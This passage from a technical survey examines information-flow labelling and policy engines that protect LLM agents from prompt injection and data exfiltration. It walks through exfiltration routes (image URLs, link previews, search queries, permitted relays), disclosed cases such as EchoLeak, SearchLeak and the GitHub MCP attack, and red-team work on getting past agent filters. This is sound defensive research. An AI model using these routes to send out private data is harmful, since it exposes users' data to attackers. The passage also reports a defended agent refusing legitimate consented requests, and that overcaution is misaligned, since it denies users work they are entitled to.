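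For the main test on their 400 scenarios, a benchmark called TaintBench, the researchers used an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini. They ran each scenario five times and counted it as flagged if a system flagged at least three runs. The FIDES-based baseline, the only system they compared with NeuroTaint, treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow. These are the results for all 13 scenario families:

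| Scenario family | Real flow? | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a planted marker | Yes | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Source's wording largely intact | Yes | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Copied string | Yes | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| Fragments of a longer source | Yes | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Paraphrase over several steps | Yes | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Borderline change in meaning | Yes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
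| Influence through a decision | Yes | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow between sessions or agents | Yes | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source marked as trusted or not labelled | Yes | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Source and sink both used, but no flow | No | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean run | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Same topic, but no flow | No | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Answer available from general knowledge | No | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| **All real flows** | Yes | 200 | 187 | 108 |
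| **All scenarios without a flow** | No | 200 | 16 | 106 |

NeuroTaint missed 13 real flows and raised 16 false alarms, while the baseline missed 92 and raised 106. Most of the baseline's false alarms came from scenarios in which the agent used both a source and a sink but no data passed between them. NeuroTaint instead raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios in which the output was merely about the same topic as the source. An agent that works on one project all day would produce many such cases, so NeuroTaint could raise far more false alarms in that setting than on this benchmark.

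The baseline, which looks for paths between tools, caught only 17 of the 40 flows through a decision. A whole-context label should catch all 40 if the source has the right label and the agent reads it earlier in the same session, because everything the agent does afterwards would inherit that label. The result therefore shows a weakness of looking for paths between tools, but is little evidence about whole-context labels.

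The benchmark also counts a flow as real if the scenario was designed to produce one, even if the agent refuses to comply. NeuroTaint's detection rate fell from 94% to 55% when the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that stronger models stop some attacks before the data reaches a sink, so part of this drop may be due to the agent behaving more safely. NeuroTaint and the baseline performed almost identically on two existing benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, but those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than data flows.

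Because NeuroTaint only audits finished runs, it can't block an action. Cai and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 review the 203 flagged scenarios, and it dismissed all 16 false alarms but also 8 real flows. The review makes the audit results easier to use, but it also takes place after the run.

### How precise do labels need to be?

Costa and colleagues argue that conservative tracking is workable if the agent plans well. With policy checks on, FIDES completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks on average than a basic agent, and 16% more with a stronger reasoning model. A better planner would have avoided some of the remaining failures. In one Slack task, the agent fetched a list of channels even though the user had already named the channel, and reading the list made the context untrusted.

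*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that, with conservative labels, every piece of data may eventually carry every label. It suggests research into labels that measure how much information an output contains about each input, into experiments that change inputs and observe the effect, and into the model's internal workings. It also notes that nobody has settled which parts of a conversation should have separate labels. Labelling each message separately is a practical choice, and a web agent could label text by the site it came from.

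The two positions overlap, since *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also cites planning that takes labels into account as a way to reduce approval requests. The benefit of precise tracking depends on whether the agent's work actually uses the restricted data. If Alex wants to invite Marco to lunch for reasons unrelated to that data, a precise tracker would remove an unnecessary block. But many of the AgentDojo banking tasks that FIDES failed require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file, for instance to schedule a payment. Because the payment depends on the file, even a perfect tracker would label the payment untrusted. Somebody would have to decide whether to trust the file for that purpose, which is called endorsement.

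## Which ways out of the agent does the policy engine not see?

Correct labels protect data only where the policy engine checks them against the recipient. An unmediated sink is a way for data to leave the agent without this check, and even a simple email assistant has several.

Suppose Alex asks the agent to summarise the unanswered emails and chart any figures in them. The agent reads emails from Priya and Marco, so its context has the readers {Alex}, and every label is correct. To make the chart, the model includes an image link to an online service that draws charts from numbers in the link's address. The answer's only declared recipient is Alex, so the engine allows it, since {Alex} ⊆ {Alex}. When the application displays the answer, it loads the image and so sends the address, which contains Priya's sales figures, to the company that runs the chart service. Nobody had declared that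 company a recipient, because showing Alex an answer didn't seem to involve sending data.

An attacker can deliberately cause the same kind of request by sending an email with instructions for the model to include an image from the attacker's server. The context would then be untrusted, but a policy that blocked Alex from seeing any answer based on untrusted text would make the agent useless for email.

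Write E for the set of people who run the servers that the application contacts while it displays the answer. The check should have been

{Alex} ∪ E ⊆ {Alex}

This fails because E includes the chart company. But the engine can't make this comparison unless the host tells it what the application will load.

Exits of this kind differ in what the engine checks and what it misses:

| Way out | What the engine checks | What it misses |
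|---|---|---|
| Answer that an application displays | Whether the user may read the answer | Requests for images and link previews |
| "Read-only" tool | Whether the tool can change anything | Private data in the search terms or address |
| Program started through a shell | The command | What the program does once it is running |
| Tool with its own network connection | The arguments, before the tool runs | Where the tool sends them |
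| Logs, telemetry and the model provider | Nothing, unless the host reports the transfer | Copies of the conversation |
| Permitted destination | The destination's name | Who can collect the data there |

### Images, links and previews

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. If a requested address contains private data, the site's owner receives that data. The user may never notice, because applications load images and link previews in the background.

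This often happens in messaging apps, many of which fetch a title and thumbnail for every link in a message. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that a preview makes the same type of request as a click, so data can leave as soon as the agent replies. The agent OpenClaw had this problem on Telegram with the default settings, and turning off link previews fixed it. Services such as Slack and Telegram often fetch previews with their own bots, so a firewall around the computer that runs the agent would not stop those requests.

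One remedy, suggested by Microsoft, is to treat links to any host outside an approved list as public channels. In the chart example, the answer's recipients would then be U, the set of everyone. U is not a subset of {Alex}, so the engine would block the answer until the host application removed the link.

OpenAI considers lists of trusted sites insufficient, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. Strict lists also cause frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. OpenAI instead checks the exact address the agent wants to load against an index of public web pages, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent may load it automatically. Otherwise the agent has to try another site or get the user's approval.

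An address that existed independently of Alex's conversation is unlikely to contain Priya's figures. But the model's choice of address can still reveal something. If it can choose among k indexed addresses on one server, a request can carry up to log₂ k bits, just as a short answer can. OpenAI claims only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself and treats the check as one layer among several. In June 2026 the company also released Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests but does not keep injected instructions out of what the model reads (Willison, 2026).

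### Tools that only read

A web search sends the query to the search company, so the search tool is a sink as well as a source. A developer may overlook this because a search changes nothing on the server, and may label the results as untrusted but set no limit on the tool's use. If Alex asks whether Priya's figures beat analysts' forecasts, the model may include the unpublished figures in a search query, which sends them outside the company without any attack.

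Microsoft's proposed rule for such tools would catch the query because it requires public arguments. But because of label creep, once the agent had read a private email, Alex would have to approve every search, even one for the weather.

OpenAI tries to detect when a request would send a third party something that the assistant learned in the conversation. It applies this check to searches and page visits in Deep Research. When the check flags a request, the system either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. This should interrupt Alex less often than a whole-context label, but it relies on detecting the private information in the request.

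Network restrictions may not cover these tools either. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that works on a user's files, runs code inside an isolated virtual machine. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, its web search and web fetch tools bypass the network controls, and its browser integration uses the user's own Chrome with active logins. If an administrator allowed the virtual machine to contact only two hosts, the agent could still reach others through the web tools or the browser.

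### Programs and tools with their own connections

Many agents have a tool that runs shell commands. The engine can check a command before it runs, but it does not control what the program does once it starts. A program with internet access can send anything it can read to anyone, so for confidentiality the safe rule is to treat starting it as a send to U. Under that rule, once the agent has read one private file, the engine would block even a routine test run. If a control outside the agent cuts the program off from the network, the developer can allow the test run without treating it as a send.

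NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, spent six months assessing agents that ranged from coding tools to always-on assistants. Most of them worked through a chat. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four failures that the team typically saw in the agents it managed to exploit:

- People could use the agent without proper authorisation.
- The agent's tools allowed arbitrary code execution.
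- Nothing restricted outgoing network connections.
- The agent had access to passwords and other secrets in plain text.

Lists of approved commands give limited protection. Developers expect a coding agent to run tests and install packages, but both run code that someone else may have written. A reviewer, human or model, therefore tends to approve commands that can do anything. An agent without a shell may have the same weakness if it can write files. If it changes a configuration file that another program later executes, that program sends the data out, and the engine has checked only the file write.

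The missing network controls made the attacking team's work much easier, because the team could connect directly to the computer where the agent ran. Where controls were strict, the team had to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable because the agent sometimes refused requests and the team had to get past its output filters. NVIDIA recommends blocking outgoing connections by default and allowing only the endpoints that the task needs.

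Network controls did not stop every leak. The team often persuaded agents to reveal secrets in the chat, which has to stay open. Several agents also held one user's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. Label checking would not prevent that kind of leak if the host treated Alex as the only person in the chat. Marco could ask for the sales figures, and the engine would approve an answer for {Alex} that Marco then read. The host has to supply the identity of the person asking.

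Ordinary tools can also open their own connections. The engine might approve sending a document to a translation tool, which then passes it to an outside service. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists tools that behave unsafely within their permitted scope among the risks that remain when the toolkit is in use.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) intercepts tool requests by modifying the libraries through which an agent calls its model. When the model's response contains a tool request, AEGIS pauses the agent and scans the arguments for dangerous patterns. It works with 14 agent frameworks, and in the researchers' tests it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. Yuan and colleagues state that AEGIS does not defend against calls made outside the modified client. The translation tool's own connection is such a call, because it never appears in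 a response from the model, so the test results are not evidence that AEGIS would block it.

### Traffic that is not a tool call

If another company runs the model, the host sends Priya's figures to that company before the agent requests any action based on them. The host could ask the engine to check this transfer, as Microsoft's ACS allows just before each model call. But the provider is not in the set {Alex}, so a strict check would stop the agent from working. In practice, the company using the agent has to decide in advance, usually by contract, that the provider may receive the data, and then either add the provider to every set of readers or exempt model calls from the rule.

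This decision becomes harder to keep track of when employees connect outside AI tools to company files. Microsoft warns that such connectors can move data out of the tenant boundary, the part of its cloud reserved for one customer, and into external systems. The warning comes from a document comparing Microsoft's assistant with competitors' products, so Microsoft has an interest in the comparison, but the data path is real. A quarantined model like the one in FIDES can create the same problem. If a different company runs that model, using it to hide the email from the main model adds that company as a recipient.

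Logs and telemetry, the usage data that software reports to its operators, create further copies. If a developer records full conversations to diagnose errors, everyone with access to the logging system can read the sales figures unless that system enforces their restrictive label. Leaving the content out of the logs avoids the leak but makes investigations harder. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Claude Cowork removes prompts and tool names from its telemetry by default, so a security team receives only metadata.

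### Permitted destinations that pass data on

Network controls often check a destination's name against a list of permitted names. This works only if everyone who can collect data at that destination is allowed to read it.

InfoQ (2026) describes an incident that an outside researcher reported to Anthropic. A malicious file caused Claude Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own file storage service, the Files API. The destination check passed because the agent needed that domain to work, but the actual recipient was the account's owner, who could be anyone.

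Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only the token issued for that session, so uploads can no longer go to somebody else's account. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make the server fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic has put more engineering effort into containment than into any other defence for its agents, and reports that many of its most surprising security failures were in containment.

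A permitted domain can also expire and be registered by someone else, so a list of trusted addresses needs maintenance. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security found a way to steal customer records from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce's fix included enforcing a list of trusted addresses and securing an expired domain that attackers could have used.

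Even an approved message to a permitted destination can carry hidden data (Metere, 2026, *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*).

### When the engine is installed but has no effect

The same result can come from a configuration error, with every exit routed through the engine and the engine allowing everything. Microsoft's threat model for the Agent Governance Toolkit lists four such errors, which the security company Periculo identified in an outside review. Suppose that Alex's company wants to block `send_email` whenever the context is confidential:

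| Error | Effect | Microsoft's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody loads the policy files | The toolkit allows every action | Load the policies and use strict mode |
| Permissive mode stays on after testing | The toolkit allows actions by default | Use strict mode in production |
| A developer registers the email tool as `contact_person` | The rule for `send_email` does not apply | Use strict mode, and name patterns instead of exact names |
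| A developer imports the toolkit but never configures it | The agent appears governed but has no effective rules | Run the toolkit's `agt doctor` and `agt audit` commands |

In strict mode, calls to the renamed tool would fail visibly because no rule would allow them. Patterns help less, since one that matches every name containing "email" would catch `send_email_v2` but not `contact_person`. AEGIS depends less on names because it gives more weight to a call's arguments, but a label check still requires knowing that the tool is a sink and who receives its output.

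It is harder for settings to prevent a developer from importing the toolkit without configuring it, because strict mode is itself a setting that somebody has to choose. Microsoft also acknowledges that a valid policy can permit too much. A configuration check is unlikely to find this problem. The developer could use a test account to try sending an email that the policy must refuse. If the email arrives, the configuration is wrong, whichever of these errors caused it.

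### Changes between the check and the action

An engine can also approve one action while the host carries out another. Software engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

Suppose the agent has read only Priya's email and drafts a reply to her. The readers are {Alex, Priya} and the recipient is Priya, so the engine allows the call. Before the email tool runs, a convenience function adds everyone from an earlier thread as recipients, including Marco. The labels, the policy and the verdict were correct for the message the engine checked, but the host also sent it to Marco, who wasn't a recipient when the engine checked it.

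Code that fills in templates, shortens text or retries failed calls can cause the same problem. In ACS, a host can also cause it by running the tool with the original arguments after receiving a "transform" verdict, since the engine approved only the altered version.

The host can guard against this by making the check the last step before the tool runs. If other code has to run in between, the host can store a fingerprint h of the checked arguments and compare it with a fingerprint of the arguments it is about to use:

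run the tool only if h(arguments now) = h(arguments checked)

This comparison detects a changed address but not a change in what the same address refers to. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams looks up a channel's members during the check. If Nina joins the channel after the check but before the message arrives, the message has a different audience even though its arguments haven't changed.

The gap is usually a fraction of a second, but human approval can stretch it to minutes. AEGIS suspends the agent for up to five minutes while a reviewer decides. The model can't make further calls during that time, but other people can still join the channel. A host that waits for approval should therefore look up the members again afterwards and ask for approval again if anyone new has joined.

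Streaming creates a similar gap for answers. Many applications display a response while the model is still writing it. If the host waits for the complete answer before submitting it to the engine, the application may already have loaded an image from the first paragraph. The host has to hold back each part until the engine has checked it, or at least keep the application from loading anything until then.

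### Disclosed cases

Several of these weaknesses appeared together in EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email and documents. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how one email from outside could make Copilot disclose data from the user's messages and files without the user clicking anything. The data left in the address of an image, which the application loaded automatically through a Microsoft Teams service on the list of permitted hosts.

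Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything.

Reddy and Gujral describe three defences: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for links and a browser rule that limited where images could come from. None of these compared labels, and the researchers propose access control based on the origin of data as an improvement. But labels alone might not have stopped the leak, because the answer went to a user who was permitted to read it. Treating unlisted hosts as public channels would also have failed, because the Teams service was listed. A policy would have had to treat that service as public too, or remove images from any answer written in an untrusted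 context.

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a 2026 case, used the same route through a different service. Researchers at Varonis showed that one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could make Copilot's enterprise search disclose emails, calendar entries and indexed files. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the data left through Bing, which was a permitted image host and could fetch a URL for the attacker.

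SearchLeak also depended on a check that came too late. Microsoft's software made the output harmless only after Copilot had finished writing, but the browser displayed the text as it arrived and had already sent the request. The Next Web describes two safeguards, this clean-up step and the list of hosts, and neither checks labels. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no evidence of malicious use. EchoLeak had used a permitted Microsoft service in the same way a year earlier, so removing one relay at a time is evidently not enough.

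The disclosure about GitHub's MCP server involved a much more ordinary exit, a public pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs, the security company that discovered the problem, describes testing the attack from Microsoft's coding-assistant example on demonstration repositories. The attack starts with a stranger's issue in a public repository. In the test, the agent published details from the user's private repositories in a pull request, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

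Publishing the pull request was a normal tool call, so a policy engine could have checked it. The test had no label check, only the confirmation prompts of Claude Desktop, the application that ran the agent. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. With correct labels, a policy could have blocked the public pull request, as in Microsoft's bug-report example.

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem through server changes alone, and suggested limiting each session to one repository. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls to public repositories for secrets and blocking any it finds by default. This catches a password, but probably not a sentence about somebody's salary. In December, GitHub (2025) announced a lockdown mode that restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories, and default content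 filtering for injected instructions. Both December measures limit what the agent reads, which makes an attack less likely but does not control where private data can go.

A 2026 entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* describes a fault in lockdown mode itself. The server stored the connection of the first person to log in and reused it for everyone's lockdown checks. If Alex logged in first, the server would look up repository information for Marco's request with Alex's credentials.

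Companies can set a policy that keeps Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing emails and documents with a given sensitivity label. In January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using confidential emails despite such a policy. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office365ITPros, 2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a code error let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected, and Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February.

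In that case, the chat answer exposed the signed-in user's own mail, so the error alone did not send anything to an outsider. The labels were present and the policy was configured correctly. A test on an inbox message would have passed, and only someone who repeated the test in every folder would have found the failure.

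## Do the published tests check these conditions?

Most published tests of label checking use simulated applications, where the researchers choose the data, write the tools and pick the attacks. They measure how often an attack succeeds or private data leaks, and how much useful work the agent completes. Missing labels and unmediated sinks could change both results only if the test includes them.

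### FIDES and CaMeL on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported that GPT-4o with no defence completed 69% of the tasks and that injections achieved the attacker's goal in about 48% of cases.

Costa and colleagues used a version of the benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, and paired each user task with every injection in the same environment. They also ran GPT-4o, chose an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools, and averaged the results over five runs. Against a basic agent without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded. With the checks on, none succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES. With the checks off, 21 succeeded against FIDES, about as many as against a simpler defence that asks the model to discard unneeded tools before it starts.

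These counts are corrected. AgentDojo's scoring showed three successful attacks on FIDES with the checks on, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none had succeeded. Across the study, some of the cases they corrected were attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful even though the policy had blocked the tool call.

The checks cost a lot of useful work. This table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

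| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| **Average** | **84.3** | **41.9** | **50.0** |

The 8% improvement that Costa and colleagues report for FIDES is the difference between the last two columns. FIDES's task completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no checks. A stronger model recovers some of this loss. In the travel tasks, FIDES went from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with OpenAI's o1. The researchers give no figures for runtime overhead, but they note that each query to the quarantined model adds delay and uses more tokens. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the overhead of such variable-based methods as substantial enough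 to limit their use in agents that have to respond quickly.

Two other groups have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using an attacker that rewrites an injection over six rounds and learns only whether each attempt worked. This exposed defences that had merely learned to recognise the benchmark's stock attack. On GPT-4o-mini, for example, the PIGuard filter blocked every stock injection but let 28% of the rewritten ones succeed. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models.

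Ma and colleagues explain that rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker against a system that tracks information flow, as long as the system's policies are correctly specified. Their test therefore assumes a correct setup and doesn't show how often people achieve one. The researchers are independent of CaMeL's designers, but four of them designed a competing system, ROPE, which is another of the ten defences.

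The other test, in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), compares a new system named ELBA with CaMeL on the Slack tasks. With policies on, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. But all four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's stock attacks even with the policies off. With models like these, the stock attacks no longer show whether a policy check works, because the model never attempts the forbidden action.

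For a harder test, the researchers simulated a model that always obeys injected instructions. They changed ELBA so that a sub-agent receiving an injection got only the attacker's text, not its original task. With the policies off, 16% to 42% of injections succeeded, depending on the model. With the policies on, none succeeded in 735 runs per model, but task completion under attack fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. The published results of this harder test cover only ELBA.

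Task completion under attack is a rough measure. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information the task needs. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the injection replaces the bill's contents, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't pay the right amount.

Neither group reran FIDES itself. Cai and colleagues came closest to an independent test, with a comparison that used a baseline based on FIDES.

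### SafeFlow and FLOWSEAL

AgentDojo measures whether an attacker's injection succeeds, so it doesn't cover accidental disclosure like the inbox example, or requests that simply persuade an agent to share too much. It also uses a single agent. Two systems from 2026 have undergone broader tests, run by their designers.

SafeFlow is for teams of agents that split a task. Its labels mark risky roles, such as reading credentials or sending data outside, rather than who may read an item. *SafeFlow* reports results on 440 harmful tasks, 110 from each of four benchmarks that cover prompt injection, unsafe tool use, risky code and harmful web browsing. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the defending model, attacks succeeded in 12.7% of cases, compared with 69.3% for undefended agents and 27.5% for the best competing defence. Average completion of harmless tasks fell from 95% to just under 91%. The defence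 added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to the average harmful task.

SafeFlow applies deterministic rules, but a language model helps assign the labels those rules depend on. Disguising the request raised the attack success rate to as much as 32.3%. Attacks designed to hide the path from source to sink succeeded in about 23% of cases.

FLOWSEAL protects one person's private records from other people who talk to that person's agent. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested it against three new kinds of request, none of which contains an injection. In terms of the inbox example, they work roughly as follows:

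- Marco shares a planning page and asks Alex's agent to fill in its section, which calls for the sales figures.
- Marco shares a list of possible sales figures and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The figure that remains is the right one.
- Marco asks by email for a one-word reply, while a separate shared page asks for the details.

The main test used 105 scenarios, three runs each, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. The comparison below is with a detailed prompt that tells the agent to check identity and consent before it shares anything, so it doesn't show how much an unprotected agent would leak:

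| Kind of request | Sensitive items leaked with the prompt | Sensitive items leaked with FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Delete the wrong entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split across two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FLOWSEAL and 44.7% with that prompt. With a simpler prompt it completed 75.9%, but it leaked far more than with FLOWSEAL. FLOWSEAL added about 1.7 cents per run and 37% to the delay, compared with no defence. It also made the agent overcautious. When the data's owner was willing to consent to a legitimate request, the agent delivered the records in only a third of cases with FLOWSEAL, compared with 61% to 86% with the other defences.

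Shim and colleagues also ran a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, using the request to delete wrong entries. The leak rate was 34.7% with PrivacyChecker, a defence whose verdicts the agent can ignore, and zero with FLOWSEAL. The test counted a leak only if a sensitive fact appeared word for word in something the agent wrote to Notion, so a paraphrase, or a copy that left by another route, would not have counted.

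No independent group appears to have repeated the SafeFlow or FLOWSEAL tests so far.

### Does FIDES leave enforcement to the model?

Shim and colleagues write that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, and that FIDES is therefore vulnerable to their three kinds of request. This contradicts the algorithm Costa and colleagues describe, in which ordinary code compares the labels with the policy before every tool call and stops if the check fails. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, also describes FIDES as enforcing labels during execution. The model chooses which tools to request and which hidden variables to open, but neither choice lets it skip the next check.

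Shim and colleagues didn't run FIDES. They explain that it has a different purpose and that they could not integrate it into their benchmark. The claim is therefore not based on a measured leak rate.

Whether FIDES would prevent these leaks depends on the developer's policies. If the agent has read Priya's email and then tries to write on Marco's planning page, the engine would block the call as long as the page-writing tool has a confidentiality policy, because Marco isn't a permitted reader. It would do so however innocent the request looked to the model. The list of possible figures is harder to protect, because a developer might not think of deleting an entry as sending information and so might give the deletion tool no confidentiality policy. The disclosure would also be an implicit flow, which the guarantee of explicit secrecy does not cover. FIDES could leak in that case, but the cause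 would be an undeclared sink rather than a model enforcing the policy.

FLOWSEAL's interceptor is ordinary code that runs on every tool call, but when text might contain protected data and the recipient is unknown, it relies on a separate language model to judge whether the text reveals any of that data. The paper tests replacing this judgement with a fixed answer. Always blocking kept the leak rate at 1.3% but reduced the completion of harmless tasks to zero, while always allowing raised the leak rate to 24.9%.

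### How complete was the coverage?

The answers to four questions show how far each test exercised the conditions on which label checking depends:

| Test | Who labelled the data and tools? | Was any source left unlabelled? | Did data persist across sessions or agents? | Could data leave outside the tested interface? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, by Costa and colleagues | The researchers, who also wrapped the tools | No source that an attack used | No | No, the applications were simulated |
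| CaMeL, by Ma and colleagues | The researchers set up the defence for the benchmark | None reported | No | No, the applications were simulated |
| CaMeL and ELBA, in *Language-Based Agent Control* | The researchers | None reported | Between an agent and its sub-agents in ELBA, but not across sessions | No, the applications were simulated |
| SafeFlow | A language model, keyword rules and the researchers' tool wrappers | Not on purpose, though the model could miss a label | Across agents within one task | Not tested |
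| FLOWSEAL, by Shim and colleagues | The researchers registered the sensitive records beforehand | None reported | Across two channels in one run, but not across sessions | Possible in the live test, but not measured |

AgentDojo comes without labels, so for the FIDES test Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. If any attack arrived in the body of an email, for instance, they treated the body of every email as untrusted. This is a reasonable way to test the policies, but it guarantees that no attack in the test can enter through a field labelled as trusted. Developers have no such guarantee, because they don't know which fields future attackers will use.

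Costa and colleagues also treated answers to the user as harmless and checked policies only before tool calls. Their simulation didn't load images when an answer appeared, so this choice had no effect on the results. In a real application, displaying the answer would have loaded the chart link and sent out Priya's figures without a policy check.

*SafeFlow* comes closest to measuring whether labels survive. When agents passed work to each other, 98.3% of the risky actions awaiting a decision still carried the label of the sensitive source, and the system reconstructed the full path from source to sink in 91.7% of cases. But these results come from a runtime that recorded every message and tool call. The paper states that its wrappers cannot make uninstrumented components visible. In its example, the link between two recorded events is missing, so the rules treat one leak as two harmless steps.

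### What the results support

These tests support the policy logic. If the labels are right and the host calls the engine, the engine stops the flows it should, and the agent can still do a fair amount of work. The tests provide little evidence about deployments in which some labels or hooks are missing.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share m of the sensitive items arrives without a label. If labelled items leak at a rate p and unlabelled ones at a rate u, then

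overall leak rate = (1 − m) × p + m × u

The published tests mostly measure p, with m at or near zero. For the shared-page request, FLOWSEAL's leak rate was 0.5%, and it rose to 28.4% when the researchers switched off the interceptor. Switching off the interceptor is not the same as omitting a label, but 28.4% can serve as a rough value for u. If one sensitive item in ten had no label, the overall rate would be

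0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 28.4% ≈ 3.3%

This is more than six times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth of items that have no label. If an attacker could identify those items and target only them, the 28.4% rate would apply.

Poor coverage can also make a system look better. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with the interceptor on and 81.2% with it off, because the interceptor no longer interfered with its actions. A company that compared two installations by task completion and the number of blocked actions could easily prefer the one with missing labels.

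### A test that removes one part at a time

A more direct test would break the conditions on purpose and record what gets out. It could run on test accounts with invented data, in a closed network:

1. List every source and every sink, including memory, attachments, error messages, logs and anything the application loads when it displays an answer.
2. Put a different random mark in each source, and give each source a label that forbids its data from reaching any outside sink.
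3. Record what arrives at each sink with equipment that doesn't depend on the host, such as a recorder on the network and the recipients' own mailboxes.
4. Run a fixed set of tasks with all labels and hooks in place.
5. Remove one label or one hook, run the same tasks again, and put it back. Repeat this for every label and hook.

Write L₀(i, j) for the share of runs in which the mark from source i reaches sink j with everything in place, and Lₖ(i, j) for the share after the removal of part k. The effect of removing that part is then

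Lₖ(i, j) − L₀(i, j)

If L₀ is above zero for any pair, the system misses a leak even with full coverage. The system fails closed at a given point if removing the label there leaves L unchanged because the engine now blocks the action, as it would with a user-only default in the inbox example.

The agent has to attempt the forbidden flows, or the test will measure the model's good behaviour. ELBA forced sub-agents to follow the attacker's text, and a scripted agent would also work. Random marks reveal only exact copies. To catch paraphrases, the test could plant invented facts and search for their meaning. To catch leaks through decisions, such as Marco's lunch invitation, it could run each task twice with different secrets and check whether anything at the sinks changes.

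The test would be fairly large but manageable. With 20 removable parts, 20 tasks and five repetitions, it would need 21 × 20 × 5 = 2,100 runs, or 100 for each configuration. If a mark never leaked in 100 independent runs, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Removing parts two at a time would add 190 configurations, so a tester would probably choose only the most worrying pairs. The test would also miss any source not on the list.

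None of the studies discussed here reports such a test, though two report parts of one. Shim and colleagues removed FLOWSEAL's interceptor, but this disabled its checks on both reads and writes, so the rise from 0.5% to 28.4% can't be traced to a particular hook. *SafeFlow* describes a version in which only three of the seven kinds of label passed between agents. Attack success rose from 12.7% to 22.8%, which is good evidence that lost labels matter, but the paper doesn't break the result down by source and sink. Both experiments used the researchers' own test environments, so neither shows which labels and hooks are missing from a product that people use.

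## What can enforce the conditions from outside the agent?

If the host skips a check or loses a label, the policy engine cannot detect the failure, but another layer of software may still stop the data. That layer can be the programming language in which the agent acts, a gateway in front of its tools, the database, the operating-system kernel or the network. The layers closest to the agent can use labels but depend on the host. Those further out are harder to bypass, but they work with processes, files and addresses rather than emails and their readers.

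### A language that rejects undeclared effects

One option is to make the agent write its actions as programs in a restricted language. ELBA, the system from *Language-Based Agent Control*, uses Haskell. In Haskell, a program's type states what data the program returns and which effects it may have, such as writing a file or opening a network connection. ELBA works as follows:

1. The developer writes the application in Haskell and declares which effects the agent may use.
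2. The model writes a short Haskell program for the task.
3. ELBA checks the program's type before running it. If the program has an undeclared effect, ELBA rejects it and returns the error to the model, which tries again.
4. ELBA runs the accepted program.

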